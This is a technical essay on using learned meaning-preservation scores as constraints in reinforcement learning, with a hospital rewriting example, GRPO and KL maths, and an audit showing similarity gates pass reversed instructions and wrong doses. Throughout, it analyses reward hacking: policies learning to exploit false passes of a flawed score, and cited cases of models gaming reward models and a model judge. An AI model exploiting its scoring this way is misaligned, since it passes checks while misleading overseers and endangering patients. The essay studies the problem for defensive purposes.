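# Learned meaning-preservation scores as constraints in reinforcement learning

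## What the scores measure and how a policy is trained against them

Reinforcement learning on text adjusts a language model by scoring what it writes and making higher-scoring outputs more probable. Developers use it to train models that translate, simplify or rewrite text, usually with the aim of improving the text in some respect while preserving its meaning. People can't read every output of a training run, so a second model checks the meaning and returns a number, called a *meaning-preservation score*. Researchers built most of these scores to compare finished systems. Whether a score still tracks meaning once a model is trained against it depends first on how the score works.

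The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible output. The *main reward* is the quantity that training should increase, such as simplicity or fluency, and a *side constraint* is a condition that the output must also meet.

Suppose a hospital trains a policy to rewrite medical instructions in plainer words. The main reward is a readability score, and the side constraint requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 between the rewrite and the original. One instruction reads "Administer one tablet orally twice daily with food." A good rewrite would be "Take one pill by mouth two times a day with a meal." A bad one would be "Administer one tablet orally twice weekly with food", which changes a single word and cuts the weekly dose to a seventh. If the bad rewrite still reached 0.85, it would be a *false pass*.

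### Equivalence, similarity and adequacy

Whether a rewrite preserves meaning depends on what the text is for. If "ibuprofen 400 mg" becomes "your painkiller", a patient with one box of tablets at home loses nothing, but a pharmacist could not fill the prescription. Researchers have defined meaning preservation in different ways.

Equivalence is the strictest. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first has to accept the second, and two texts are equivalent if each entails the other. Dropping "with food" from the tablet instruction breaks equivalence, because the original entails the shorter version but not the reverse. Equivalence is often too strict for simplification, since a plain-language leaflet leaves details out on purpose.

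The annual competitions described in *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) score sentence similarity from 0, for completely dissimilar sentences, to 5, for complete equivalence. Scores below 5 depend largely on shared topic and detail. For example, "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" illustrate a 2 because both mention flying and the nest, even though the movement is in opposite directions. A single similarity score leaves out features such as negation, as *One Model to Rule them all* (2017) points out, so similarity complements entailment but cannot replace it.

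In translation, adequacy is how much of the source's content a translation conveys, and fluency is how well it reads. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) separated the two artificially by pairing source texts with random human-written sentences, which are fluent but wholly inadequate, and then shuffling the words to destroy the fluency as well. Human ratings seldom separate them so cleanly. In direct assessment, the most common rating method, annotators give each translation one number from 0 to 100 that reflects both adequacy and fluency.

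### Word overlap and embeddings

The oldest automatic scores count shared words. BLEU, for two decades the standard in machine translation, compares a candidate text with a reference text that counts as correct. For each n from 1 to 4 it takes pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and counts no sequence more often than the reference contains it. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, gives the formula:

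BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

The weights wₙ are usually a quarter each, and BP penalizes candidates that are too short. A related score, chrF, compares sequences of characters, so "tablet" and "tablets" partly match.

The bad rewrite about the tablets shares seven of its eight words with the original instruction and has a BLEU score of 0.59 against it. The good rewrite shares only the words "one" and "with" and no two-word sequence, and it scores 0. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example in which BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" when the reference is "people like foreign cars".

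Embedding similarity is the usual way around this. An encoder turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) took BERT, a pretrained language model that outputs one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and averaged those vectors into one per sentence. They then trained the encoder on about a million sentence pairs labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Across seven similarity datasets, the rank correlation between the cosines and human ratings averaged 74.9 out of 100, compared with 54.8 for averaged BERT vectors without the extra training. Swapping the two texts does not change their cosine, so the cosine alone cannot distinguish an omission from an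 addition.

BERTScore keeps the tokens apart. It matches every token vector xᵢ of the reference with the most similar token vector x̂ⱼ of the candidate, and the other way round:

recall = average over i of maxⱼ (xᵢ · x̂ⱼ)

precision = average over j of maxᵢ (xᵢ · x̂ⱼ)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here "pill" can match "tablet". Recall falls when a token in the original has no good match in the rewrite, and precision falls when the rewrite adds a token that has no good match in the original.

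A rank correlation shows that a score orders pairs roughly as people do, but not where on the scale an acceptable paraphrase begins, so it can't explain why the hospital should require 0.85 rather than 0.75. Zhang and colleagues found that their raw scores occupied only a narrow part of the possible range, so they computed the average score b of randomly paired sentences and rescaled each score s to (s − b)/(1 − b). If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 would become 0.25. The same threshold may well mean something quite different with another encoder, and the only sound way to set it is on human-labelled examples from the task.

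### Scores trained on human ratings

A learned translation metric predicts the rating a person would give, rather than relying on geometry alone. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) feeds the reference and the candidate into BERT together, then applies a linear layer to BERT's summary vector for the pair, v, to predict the rating ŷ = Wv + b. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the human rating. Because human ratings are scarce, Sellam et al. first trained the model on about 6.5 million artificial pairs. They made these from Wikipedia sentences by masking words and refilling the gaps, translating the sentences into another language and back, and deleting words at random.

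BLEURT never sees the source text. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, brought it in. Their main design encodes source s, candidate h and reference r separately and joins the vectors into one long input for a small network:

[h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication. The products and differences help the network detect where the candidate differs from the source and the reference. Training the network without the reference gives *quality estimation*, which suits reinforcement learning because the policy can then be trained on any text, even if it has no human translation.

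More recent metrics handle both situations in one model. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, run the same network on the candidate with the source, with the reference, and with both. The network also tags the words that it classifies as errors by severity. The tags follow the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which professional translators mark each error in a text, and they yield a penalty e and a further score:

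e = minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors

score = (25 − e)/25, or 0 if e reaches 25

The final score is a weighted average of the source-only prediction (1/9), the two predictions that use a reference (1/3 each), and the score from the error tags (2/9). Google's MetricX also works with or without a reference. For the 2025 version, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained the open 12-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3 on a mix of direct assessments and MQM ratings, with a label in the input marking which kind of score to predict. They added artificial bad translations, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because ordinary rating data contain too few such examples.

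All these metrics predict quality, and meaning is only one part of quality. The MQM ratings behind COMET cover style and fluency as well as accuracy. Under the xCOMET formula, a translation with one major mistranslation and five minor style errors has a penalty of 10 and a score of 0.60. Correcting only the style errors raises the score to 0.80. When such a metric serves as a side constraint on meaning, a policy can therefore offset a mistranslation by improving style.

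### Entailment models and model judges

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and outputs the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral to it. To test for equivalence, a developer runs the model on the texts in both orders and requires entailment each time, for instance by using the smaller of the two entailment probabilities as the score. If only the original entails the rewrite, the rewrite has omitted something, and if only the rewrite entails the original, it has added something. A hospital that tolerates omissions but not additions could keep only the check from original to rewrite, but that check would not catch the loss of "with food".

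A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess whether two texts have the same meaning, or how good a translation is. The prompts vary a good deal. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) has OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score each passage from the source alone, without listing errors or giving reasons. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) prompts open models of under 30 billion parameters for a score, a list of errors, corrections and a fully edited translation in a single pass.

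How large language model judges compare with trained metrics depends on whether they are scoring whole translation systems or single passages. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests automatic scores against human ratings every year. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking systems, while older metrics that use a reference translation did better on single passages. The second result matters more for training, because a policy receives its reward one output at a time, so scoring errors that would average out over a test set directly affect the update.

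### Training a policy on a score

Reinforcement learning uses only the numerical value of a score. If π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y on input x, and R(y) is the reward, training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average of R(y) over outputs drawn from π. In the hospital's case, one pass samples a few rewrites of the tablet instruction, scores each, and shifts the model's parameters to make the better rewrites more probable and the worse ones less so. Training then moves on to the next instruction. In REINFORCE, the oldest method of this kind, the shift for each sample is proportional to (R(y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x), where b is a baseline such as the average reward.

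In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) trained English-to-German and English-to-French translation models in this way, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. They tried three rewards: BLEU, COMET and the quality-estimation version of COMET, which needs no reference translation. Both versions of COMET worked better than BLEU, and the reference-free version was surprisingly competitive.

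*Minimum risk training*, an older approach that researchers adapted to neural translation in 2016, works on a fixed set of candidates for each input. It rescales the policy's probabilities so that they sum to one over the set,

Q(y) = π(y | x)^α / Σ π(y′ | x)^α

and minimises the risk Σ Q(y) Δ(y), where Δ(y) is a loss such as one minus the score and α controls how sharply Q favours the likelier candidates. The effect is to push up every candidate whose loss lies below the weighted average of the set.

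*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also compares outputs with their neighbours. It samples a group of outputs for one input and converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable, again with a cap on the step. If four rewrites earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88 give the same advantages. An error that raises every reward in the group by the same amount cancels out. But when the rewrites differ by little more than noise in the score, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies that noise until it affects the advantages as much as real differences would.

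Most current set-ups add a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which holds the policy near the model π₀ from which training started. It subtracts from the reward

β × (log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x))

averaged over the policy's outputs. An output that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start costs 2.3β. The policy that strikes the best balance gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(R(y)/β). Take two rewrites that were equally likely at the start and whose rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 0.05 the better-scoring one ends up about seven times as likely as the other, and with β at 0.01 about 22,000 times. The penalty measures distance from the starting model and makes no comparison with the source text, so a wrong dose that the starting model already found plausible costs nothing extra.

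### Metrics and reward models

In most work on chatbots, the number R(y) comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences between answers. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of object, since both take generated text and return a measure of how good it is. He also argues that two research communities study them with little contact. References from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the citations he counted.

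He also tested CometKiwi, a 2022 quality-estimation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation questions of a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. From English into Chinese it chose correctly 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. From English into German it reached 68%, ahead of GPT-4o's 61% and just behind the 69% of Aya Expanse, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Into English it did worse than both, by as much as 18 points from Chinese. The results show that the benchmark's designers had overlooked a serious competitor from the neighbouring field, but the models compared are now old, and the test is weak evidence that small metrics beat large judges in general.

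Using metrics as rewards is well established. Gehrmann traces the practice from word-overlap scores, which could lead to disfluent text when used as rewards, to BLEURT, which its developers published in 2020 and others tried as a reward the following year. He still advises against merging the fields, citing Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Metrics are usually validated by their correlation with human ratings of outputs from existing systems, but a reward has to rank outputs that the policy found by following that same reward.

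## Why a side constraint comes under pressure

A side constraint looks safer than a reward because the policy only has to clear a threshold. How much safer it is depends on how the developer implements the constraint in training and on which outputs above the threshold earn the most main reward.

### Forms of constraint

Write r(y) for the main reward of an output y, s(y) for its meaning-preservation score, and τ for the threshold, which is 0.85 in the hospital's case. The simplest arrangement is a weighted sum:

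R(y) = r(y) + λ s(y)

The weight λ trades readability against meaning at a fixed rate, so strictly speaking this is not a constraint. If λ is 1, a rewrite that gains 0.20 in readability and loses 0.15 in similarity counts as an improvement, whether the similarity drops from 0.95 to 0.80 or from 0.60 to 0.45.

A hard gate pays nothing below the threshold:

R(y) = r(y) if s(y) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

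As long as the main reward is positive, a rewrite that fails the gate gets less reward than one that passes. But a rewrite that scores 0.86 for meaning preservation gets the same reward as an equally readable one that scores 0.99, so the policy can let the score fall to the threshold for even the smallest gain in readability. If every sampled rewrite of an instruction fails the gate, they all get a reward of 0, and GRPO has no differences within the group to learn from. *AP-GRPO* (2026), a method for reconstructing impaired speech, avoids the gate's sudden step by adding the logarithm of a graded gate value to the reward.

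With a Lagrange multiplier, the weight in the sum moves during training. The policy maximizes the average of r(y) + λ(s(y) − τ), and after each batch the multiplier changes by

λ ← max(0, λ + η (τ − average of s))

where η is a step size. If a batch averages 0.80, λ goes up by 0.05η, and if it averages 0.90, λ comes down by the same amount. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) brings this kind of rule to GRPO. In a run described in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier climbed while the model was over its limit on harmful output and fell once the model was under it. The developer no longer has to guess the exchange rate, but still has to choose the threshold, and in the same work a looser threshold made the model more helpful and less harmless.

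The multiplier depends on the average score, so the policy can offset a low score on one output with higher scores on others. For example, nine rewrites at 0.90 and one at 0.40 average exactly 0.85. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot to be helpful while limiting harm, as measured by a learned cost model. They first defined the limit for every response, then relaxed it to a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible response.

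Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the consequence "safety compensation". With a limit of 0, a very safe response that costs −10 more than offsets an unsafe one that costs 5. Their alternative counts only the excess over the limit, so that safe responses can't cancel unsafe ones. For a meaning-preservation score, the corresponding condition is

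average of max(0, τ − s(y)) = 0

The ten rewrites above fail it, with an average shortfall of 0.045 that comes entirely from the one bad rewrite.

Compensation on this scale does occur. Peng and colleagues tested the public Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. Its average cost was −12.50, far inside the limit, but 9.4% of its responses exceeded the limit. Their own version cut that share to 3.9%. GPT-4, judging a partly different set of prompts, rated 51% of the Safe RLHF model's responses safe and 72% of theirs. GPT-4 and the cost model ranked the two versions the same way, but GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe. The different prompts may explain some of that gap, so it doesn't cleanly measure how far training had exploited the cost model.

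Newer work strengthens the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires statistical confidence that the trained model meets its limit, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that constrains the distribution of costs instead of their mean. However, all of these limits apply to the score, so an output that changes the meaning but still gets a passing score satisfies them.

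### Three premises

The argument that training will wear a side constraint down has three premises:

1. The score has false passes.
2. The policy can find them.
3. False passes earn more main reward than faithful outputs.

If all three are true, training makes false passes more probable and faithful outputs less probable, while the constraint still appears to hold. For example, a GRPO group might contain four rewrites of the tablet instruction that all pass the gate. Three are faithful, with readability scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The fourth, "Take one pill with food", omits how often to take the pill but scores 0.9. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The update therefore makes the unfaithful rewrite more probable and all three faithful ones less probable.

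A learned score almost certainly has errors, but the errors that matter in a constraint differ somewhat from those that matter in a reward. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere does no damage, because it still ranks outputs correctly. But in a constraint with a threshold of 0.85, a score that is 0.05 too high everywhere admits every rewrite that deserves 0.80. Conversely, a score that misorders outputs far above the threshold would be a poor reward but could still work well as a constraint.

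The policy's chance of finding false passes depends first on how common they are. If 3% of its rewrites are false passes, a group of 16 contains at least one 39% of the time. If only one rewrite in a million is a false pass, that falls to 0.0016%. These frequencies can change during reinforcement learning, since each update changes what the policy samples next, and a slightly rewarded habit can lead to a more pronounced one.

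There is good evidence that this happens without anyone intending it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" persona. The reward model scored outputs higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the trained models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used those models' outputs to train further models, which spread the pattern. Wahi describes a case closer to meaning preservation, in which the optimizer rewrote a system's prompt and left its weights unchanged. One revision raised the rate at which a model judge accepted the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its job.

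It is less clear whether a stronger policy finds more such flaws. Rogero reports mixed results on whether more capable models exploit their scoring more often, though their exploits do become more sophisticated. The second premise is therefore reliable for common errors but uncertain for very rare ones.

The third depends on the task. It is plausible in simplification, because leaving out a condition makes a sentence shorter and easier to read. If the hospital instead trained a policy to correct spelling, false passes would have no advantage, because a rewrite with the wrong dose would be no better spelled than one with the right dose.

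### How much the third premise matters

Suppose the starting policy produces 1,000 rewrites, of which 900 are faithful and 100 are not. The score accepts 855 of the faithful ones and 30 of the others. The share of unfaithful rewrites falls from 10% to 3.4% (30 of 885), so the score is useful as a filter.

Now the developer draws n accepted rewrites at random and keeps the one with the highest main reward. This is best-of-n sampling, which researchers often study alongside reinforcement learning because it optimizes for a score without any training. If every false pass beats every faithful rewrite on the main reward, the winner is bad whenever the draw includes at least one false pass:

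P(bad) = 1 − (855/885)ⁿ

The best of 16 is then bad 42% of the time, and the best of 64 is bad 89% of the time. If the main reward is unrelated to faithfulness, the winner is bad 3.4% of the time for every n, the same rate as any other accepted rewrite.

Most tasks probably lie somewhere between. Suppose false passes earn δ more main reward on average than faithful rewrites, with the same spread around the average. Since the best policy under a KL penalty weights outputs by exp(R/β), among accepted outputs

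odds of a bad rewrite = (30/855) × exp(δ/β)

If bad rewrites earn 0.1 more main reward than faithful ones, their share rises to 21% when the penalty weight β is 0.05, and to 99.9% when β is 0.01. If both earn the same, the share stays at 3.4% however small β is. If faithful rewrites earn 0.1 more, the share falls to 0.5% at a β of 0.05, so training on the main reward helps preserve meaning. Even with a flawed score and a capable policy, the constraint therefore breaks only if bad rewrites earn more main reward than faithful ones.

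A developer can check the third premise before training by having people label a few hundred accepted outputs and comparing the main rewards of the good and bad ones. But this sample comes from the starting policy, and training may produce kinds of false passes that the sample doesn't contain.

### What happens to a reward under optimization

Most research on this problem concerns rewards rather than constraints. The standard experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for what they wanted to measure, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score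 kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted separately in each case, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues fitted it to results for n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

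The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. In the rewriting example, the share of bad outputs can therefore rise from 3.4% to 89% within a divergence of 3.2 from the accepted starting outputs, so a modest KL divergence doesn't guarantee that little has changed. The gold-score experiments reached a divergence of about 10. Adding a KL penalty in those experiments acted like stopping the run early, and the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

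They also worked out what happens when the proxy is simply the gold score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score is worth

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. With equal variances the policy gets half of what the proxy promises, but more optimization never makes the output worse. Since the gold score did fall in the experiments, the proxies' errors can't all have been of this harmless kind. The same distinction underlies the third premise: errors unrelated to quality shrink the gain, and errors that favor bad outputs can reverse it.

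Correcting one known error doesn't necessarily help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Long answers were known to be favored, but correcting for length did not reduce the overoptimization and may have made it worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger. A developer who could measure the true reward during optimization could then easily recognize the best place to stop, but measuring it usually takes substantial resources.

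#### Why validation misses the problem

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain how a score can pass every check before training and still fail during it. They call a score a correlated proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, and they define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that lowers the true reward below the base policy's. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars tried to improve traffic, with average speed as the proxy. Higher speeds went with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers, but the optimized cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving quickly while the cars behind them didn't move.

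The correlations with human ratings that vouch for learned translation metrics have the same weakness. An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how little such a correlation can guarantee. A model has three possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
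| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Over the starting distribution, the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88, which would please most metric developers. Yet the worst output, C, has the highest reward. Under a KL penalty, the best policy produces C about 5% of the time when β is 0.05 and 69% of the time when β is 0.005.

Correlation does provide some protection as long as the policy stays close to home. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the change in true reward, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a related one by assuming the worst true reward that fits the correlation:

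true gain ≥ ρ g − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here ρ is the correlation and g is the proxy gain. Both g and the true gain are in standard deviations under the base policy. χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy, and it grows much faster than the KL divergence when the policy favors outputs that were rare under the base policy. With ρ at 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.2 when χ² is 2. When χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.24, so the true objective may have fallen despite the same proxy gain.

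In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a larger reward model again stood in for the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94. Staying close to the base policy prevented the drop, but the gain over not training at all was small, and the comparison used the penalty strengths that scored best on the true reward.

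Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, connect the useful amount of optimization to the data behind the score. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The first term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and, in the model, give no information about any others. If the quality of responses is normally distributed, the best of 2M is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. Once K exceeds about log M, increasing it further adds risk without a reliable gain.

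The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, by a factor of 500 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy, and translation metrics learn from ratings rather than comparisons, so the numbers won't transfer directly. But if something like this law holds for meaning-preservation scores, collecting more human ratings will only slowly extend the range over which a score is safe to optimize.

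### Whether the pressure is bounded

A defender of side constraints can object that these experiments maximized the flawed score, whereas a constraint only has to be satisfied. Once the policy reaches 0.85, there is no further pressure to raise the score.

A hard gate, or a multiplier that has fallen to zero, gives the policy no incentive to reach the highest scores, where some of the strangest text may be found. A weighted sum lacks this protection because every further increase in the score still raises the reward. Mixed designs can lack it too, even though they include a constraint. Constrained training in the AP-GRPO style keeps pushing the gated score upward after the policy has met the constraint and the multiplier has reached zero, because the same score also appears in the reward.

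Even a strictly enforced gate lets some unfaithful rewrites through. In the best-of-64 calculation, all accepted rewrites counted the same on meaning preservation, and selecting among them for readability alone made 89% of the results bad. The pressure comes from the main reward, which the policy keeps maximizing after it meets the constraint. When more readable rewrites tend to have lower similarity scores, this pressure moves the policy down to the threshold, where faithful and unfaithful rewrites are likely to be hardest to tell apart.

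Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) provide the best experimental support for the objection in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured word overlap with a reference reply, including synonyms, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they maximized either score alone, an evaluation score rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation results over both scores and used its highest point to set a threshold for each. These thresholds worked better than the points where the evaluation score had peaked when each score was maximized alone. New policies had to reach the thresholds while staying as close as possible to the starting model.

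This worked better than ordinary PPO on a weighted sum. A version that held both scores at their thresholds did slightly better than one that only required the scores to reach them, which let the intent score drift past its threshold. Setting the thresholds 10% too high made the results worse, and setting them 10% too low made performance level off early. The evaluation score was an average of other automatic metrics, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have preferred the replies.

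It does show that a well-placed threshold can limit the pressure on a score. But the main reward in those runs was closeness to the starting model, which gives false passes no particular advantage, so the third premise was absent by design. The hospital, by contrast, wants its policy to move away from the original wording and make the text as readable as possible. Moskovitz and colleagues also needed repeated access to the evaluation score to find the thresholds.

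To bound the pressure on the constraint, the developer has to limit how strongly training optimizes the policy for the main reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a much more general setting. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable optimizer of almost any outcome-based objective does catastrophically badly, while one with the right limit on its capability does well. A developer could cap the readability reward or stop training early, though either sacrifices some of the improvement that the training was for. Laidlaw and colleagues remark that constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. When the constraint is a learned meaning-preservation score, much of that difficulty is knowing which changes of meaning the score fails to detect.

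## Similar wording and same meaning: what the scores fail to notice

Developers already use embedding similarity as a gate in software that involves no reinforcement learning. Among toolkits for building applications on language models, LangChain treats a document as redundant at a cosine similarity of 0.95, and LlamaIndex accepts an answer as correct at 0.8. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined which changes of meaning such gates let through. Nobody had trained a policy against these gates, so the errors Frias found occur even without optimization against the score.

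### Reversing and restating

Reversing an instruction usually requires changing only one or two words, while a faithful restatement can change nearly every word. In "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness," replacing "withhold" with "administer" reverses the instruction and leaves the other ten words unchanged. "Anyone whose chest feels tight must not get the trial medicine" keeps the meaning but shares only "chest" and "the" with the original. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number that occur in either, is 0.83 for the reversal and 0.10 for the restatement. In Frias's test sentences, the averages were about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for restatements.

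Cosine scores follow wording closely. Across nine encoder configurations and 20 source sentences, reversing a sentence's meaning moved its vector less than restating it faithfully did in all 180 comparisons. Frias briefly treated this as a main finding about embeddings, then withdrew it because wording and meaning had changed together. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether the encoders fail to detect reversals or just give more weight to wording.

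To separate the two, Frias wrote four variants of each source sentence. Two lead to the same decision as the original and two to the opposite one, and each pair has one variant with close wording and one with distant wording. For the hospital's tablet instruction, the design would look like this:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Administer one tablet by mouth twice daily with food. | Take one pill by mouth two times a day with a meal. |
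| Opposite decision | Never administer one tablet orally twice daily with food. | Patients must go without this medicine at mealtimes. |

There were ten source sentences for each of two tasks, and 80 pairs in all. The results are in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the score always ranks the unfaithful pair higher.

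All nine configurations separated close from distant wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.975. With wording held fixed, their AUROCs for separating same from opposite decisions ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. Frias then kept only the pairs that people would naturally write, which were reversals in close wording and restatements in distant wording. The AUROC dropped to 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of encoder and task and was at most 0.04 in the other five. A developer who tested an encoder only on these natural pairs would conclude that it scores opposite meanings as more similar than matching ones.

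The better encoders carry some of the information needed to tell a reversal from a paraphrase. When both had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, the two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, distinguished them with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. However, a gate needs a single threshold, and the best thresholds for close and distant wording differed by a median of 0.26 in cosine. Frias tried five thresholds between 0.30 and 0.95, taken from real software and guidance. At these thresholds, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs rejected) had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.700.

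### A guard that accepted everything

Frias also audited a production system's "drift guard", which checks whether a rewritten instruction is still the same instruction and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The test had 56 edits that broke the meaning, including 30 written in a separate session with no access to the earlier examples or the code. The guard caught none of the 56. Every edit scored at least 0.832, and the change from "withhold" to "administer" scored 0.9608. The guard also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, so it never raised an alarm during the test.

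A guard that catches 5.2% of such edits would miss all 56 only one time in 20 if the edits were a random sample. They were written as test cases, so this is only a rough guide to how poor the guard is.

A higher threshold would help very little. At the hospital's 0.85, this guard would have stopped at least the lowest-scoring edit and still accepted every faithful rewrite, the lowest of which scored 0.869. But even with the threshold tuned on the test data, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58. The AUROCs by type of edit show why:

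| Type of edit | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The scores were close to chance on negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings, and much worse on weakened obligations and changed quantities. In the second set, an edit with the wrong quantity had a higher cosine than a faithful rewrite in about 93% of pairings. The hospital's bad rewrite, which changed "twice daily" to "twice weekly", is an edit of this type.

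Such a gate would give a policy the wrong incentives. Replacing a medical term with a familiar word lowers the cosine, while a wrong dose barely affects it. A policy whose rewrites are already near the threshold therefore has little room for further accurate simplification, but it can drop a "must" or a number and still pass.

The audit is small, with ten pairs in each cell of the design. One annotator labeled the pairs, and one language model generated the texts, which were mostly short software and clinical instructions. Most of the confidence intervals for single encoders include 0.5. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end, so the zero out of 56 is weak evidence of how often other guards fail.

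### Why the obvious repairs failed

Frias tested three repairs on both sets of edits. The first replaced the guard's encoder with mxbai, one of the two encoders that had done best when wording was held fixed. It scored 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the second, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. In real rewrites the wording varies, and faithful rewrites tend to differ more from the original wording than harmful edits do, so the encoder's sensitivity to wording outweighed any sensitivity to the decision.

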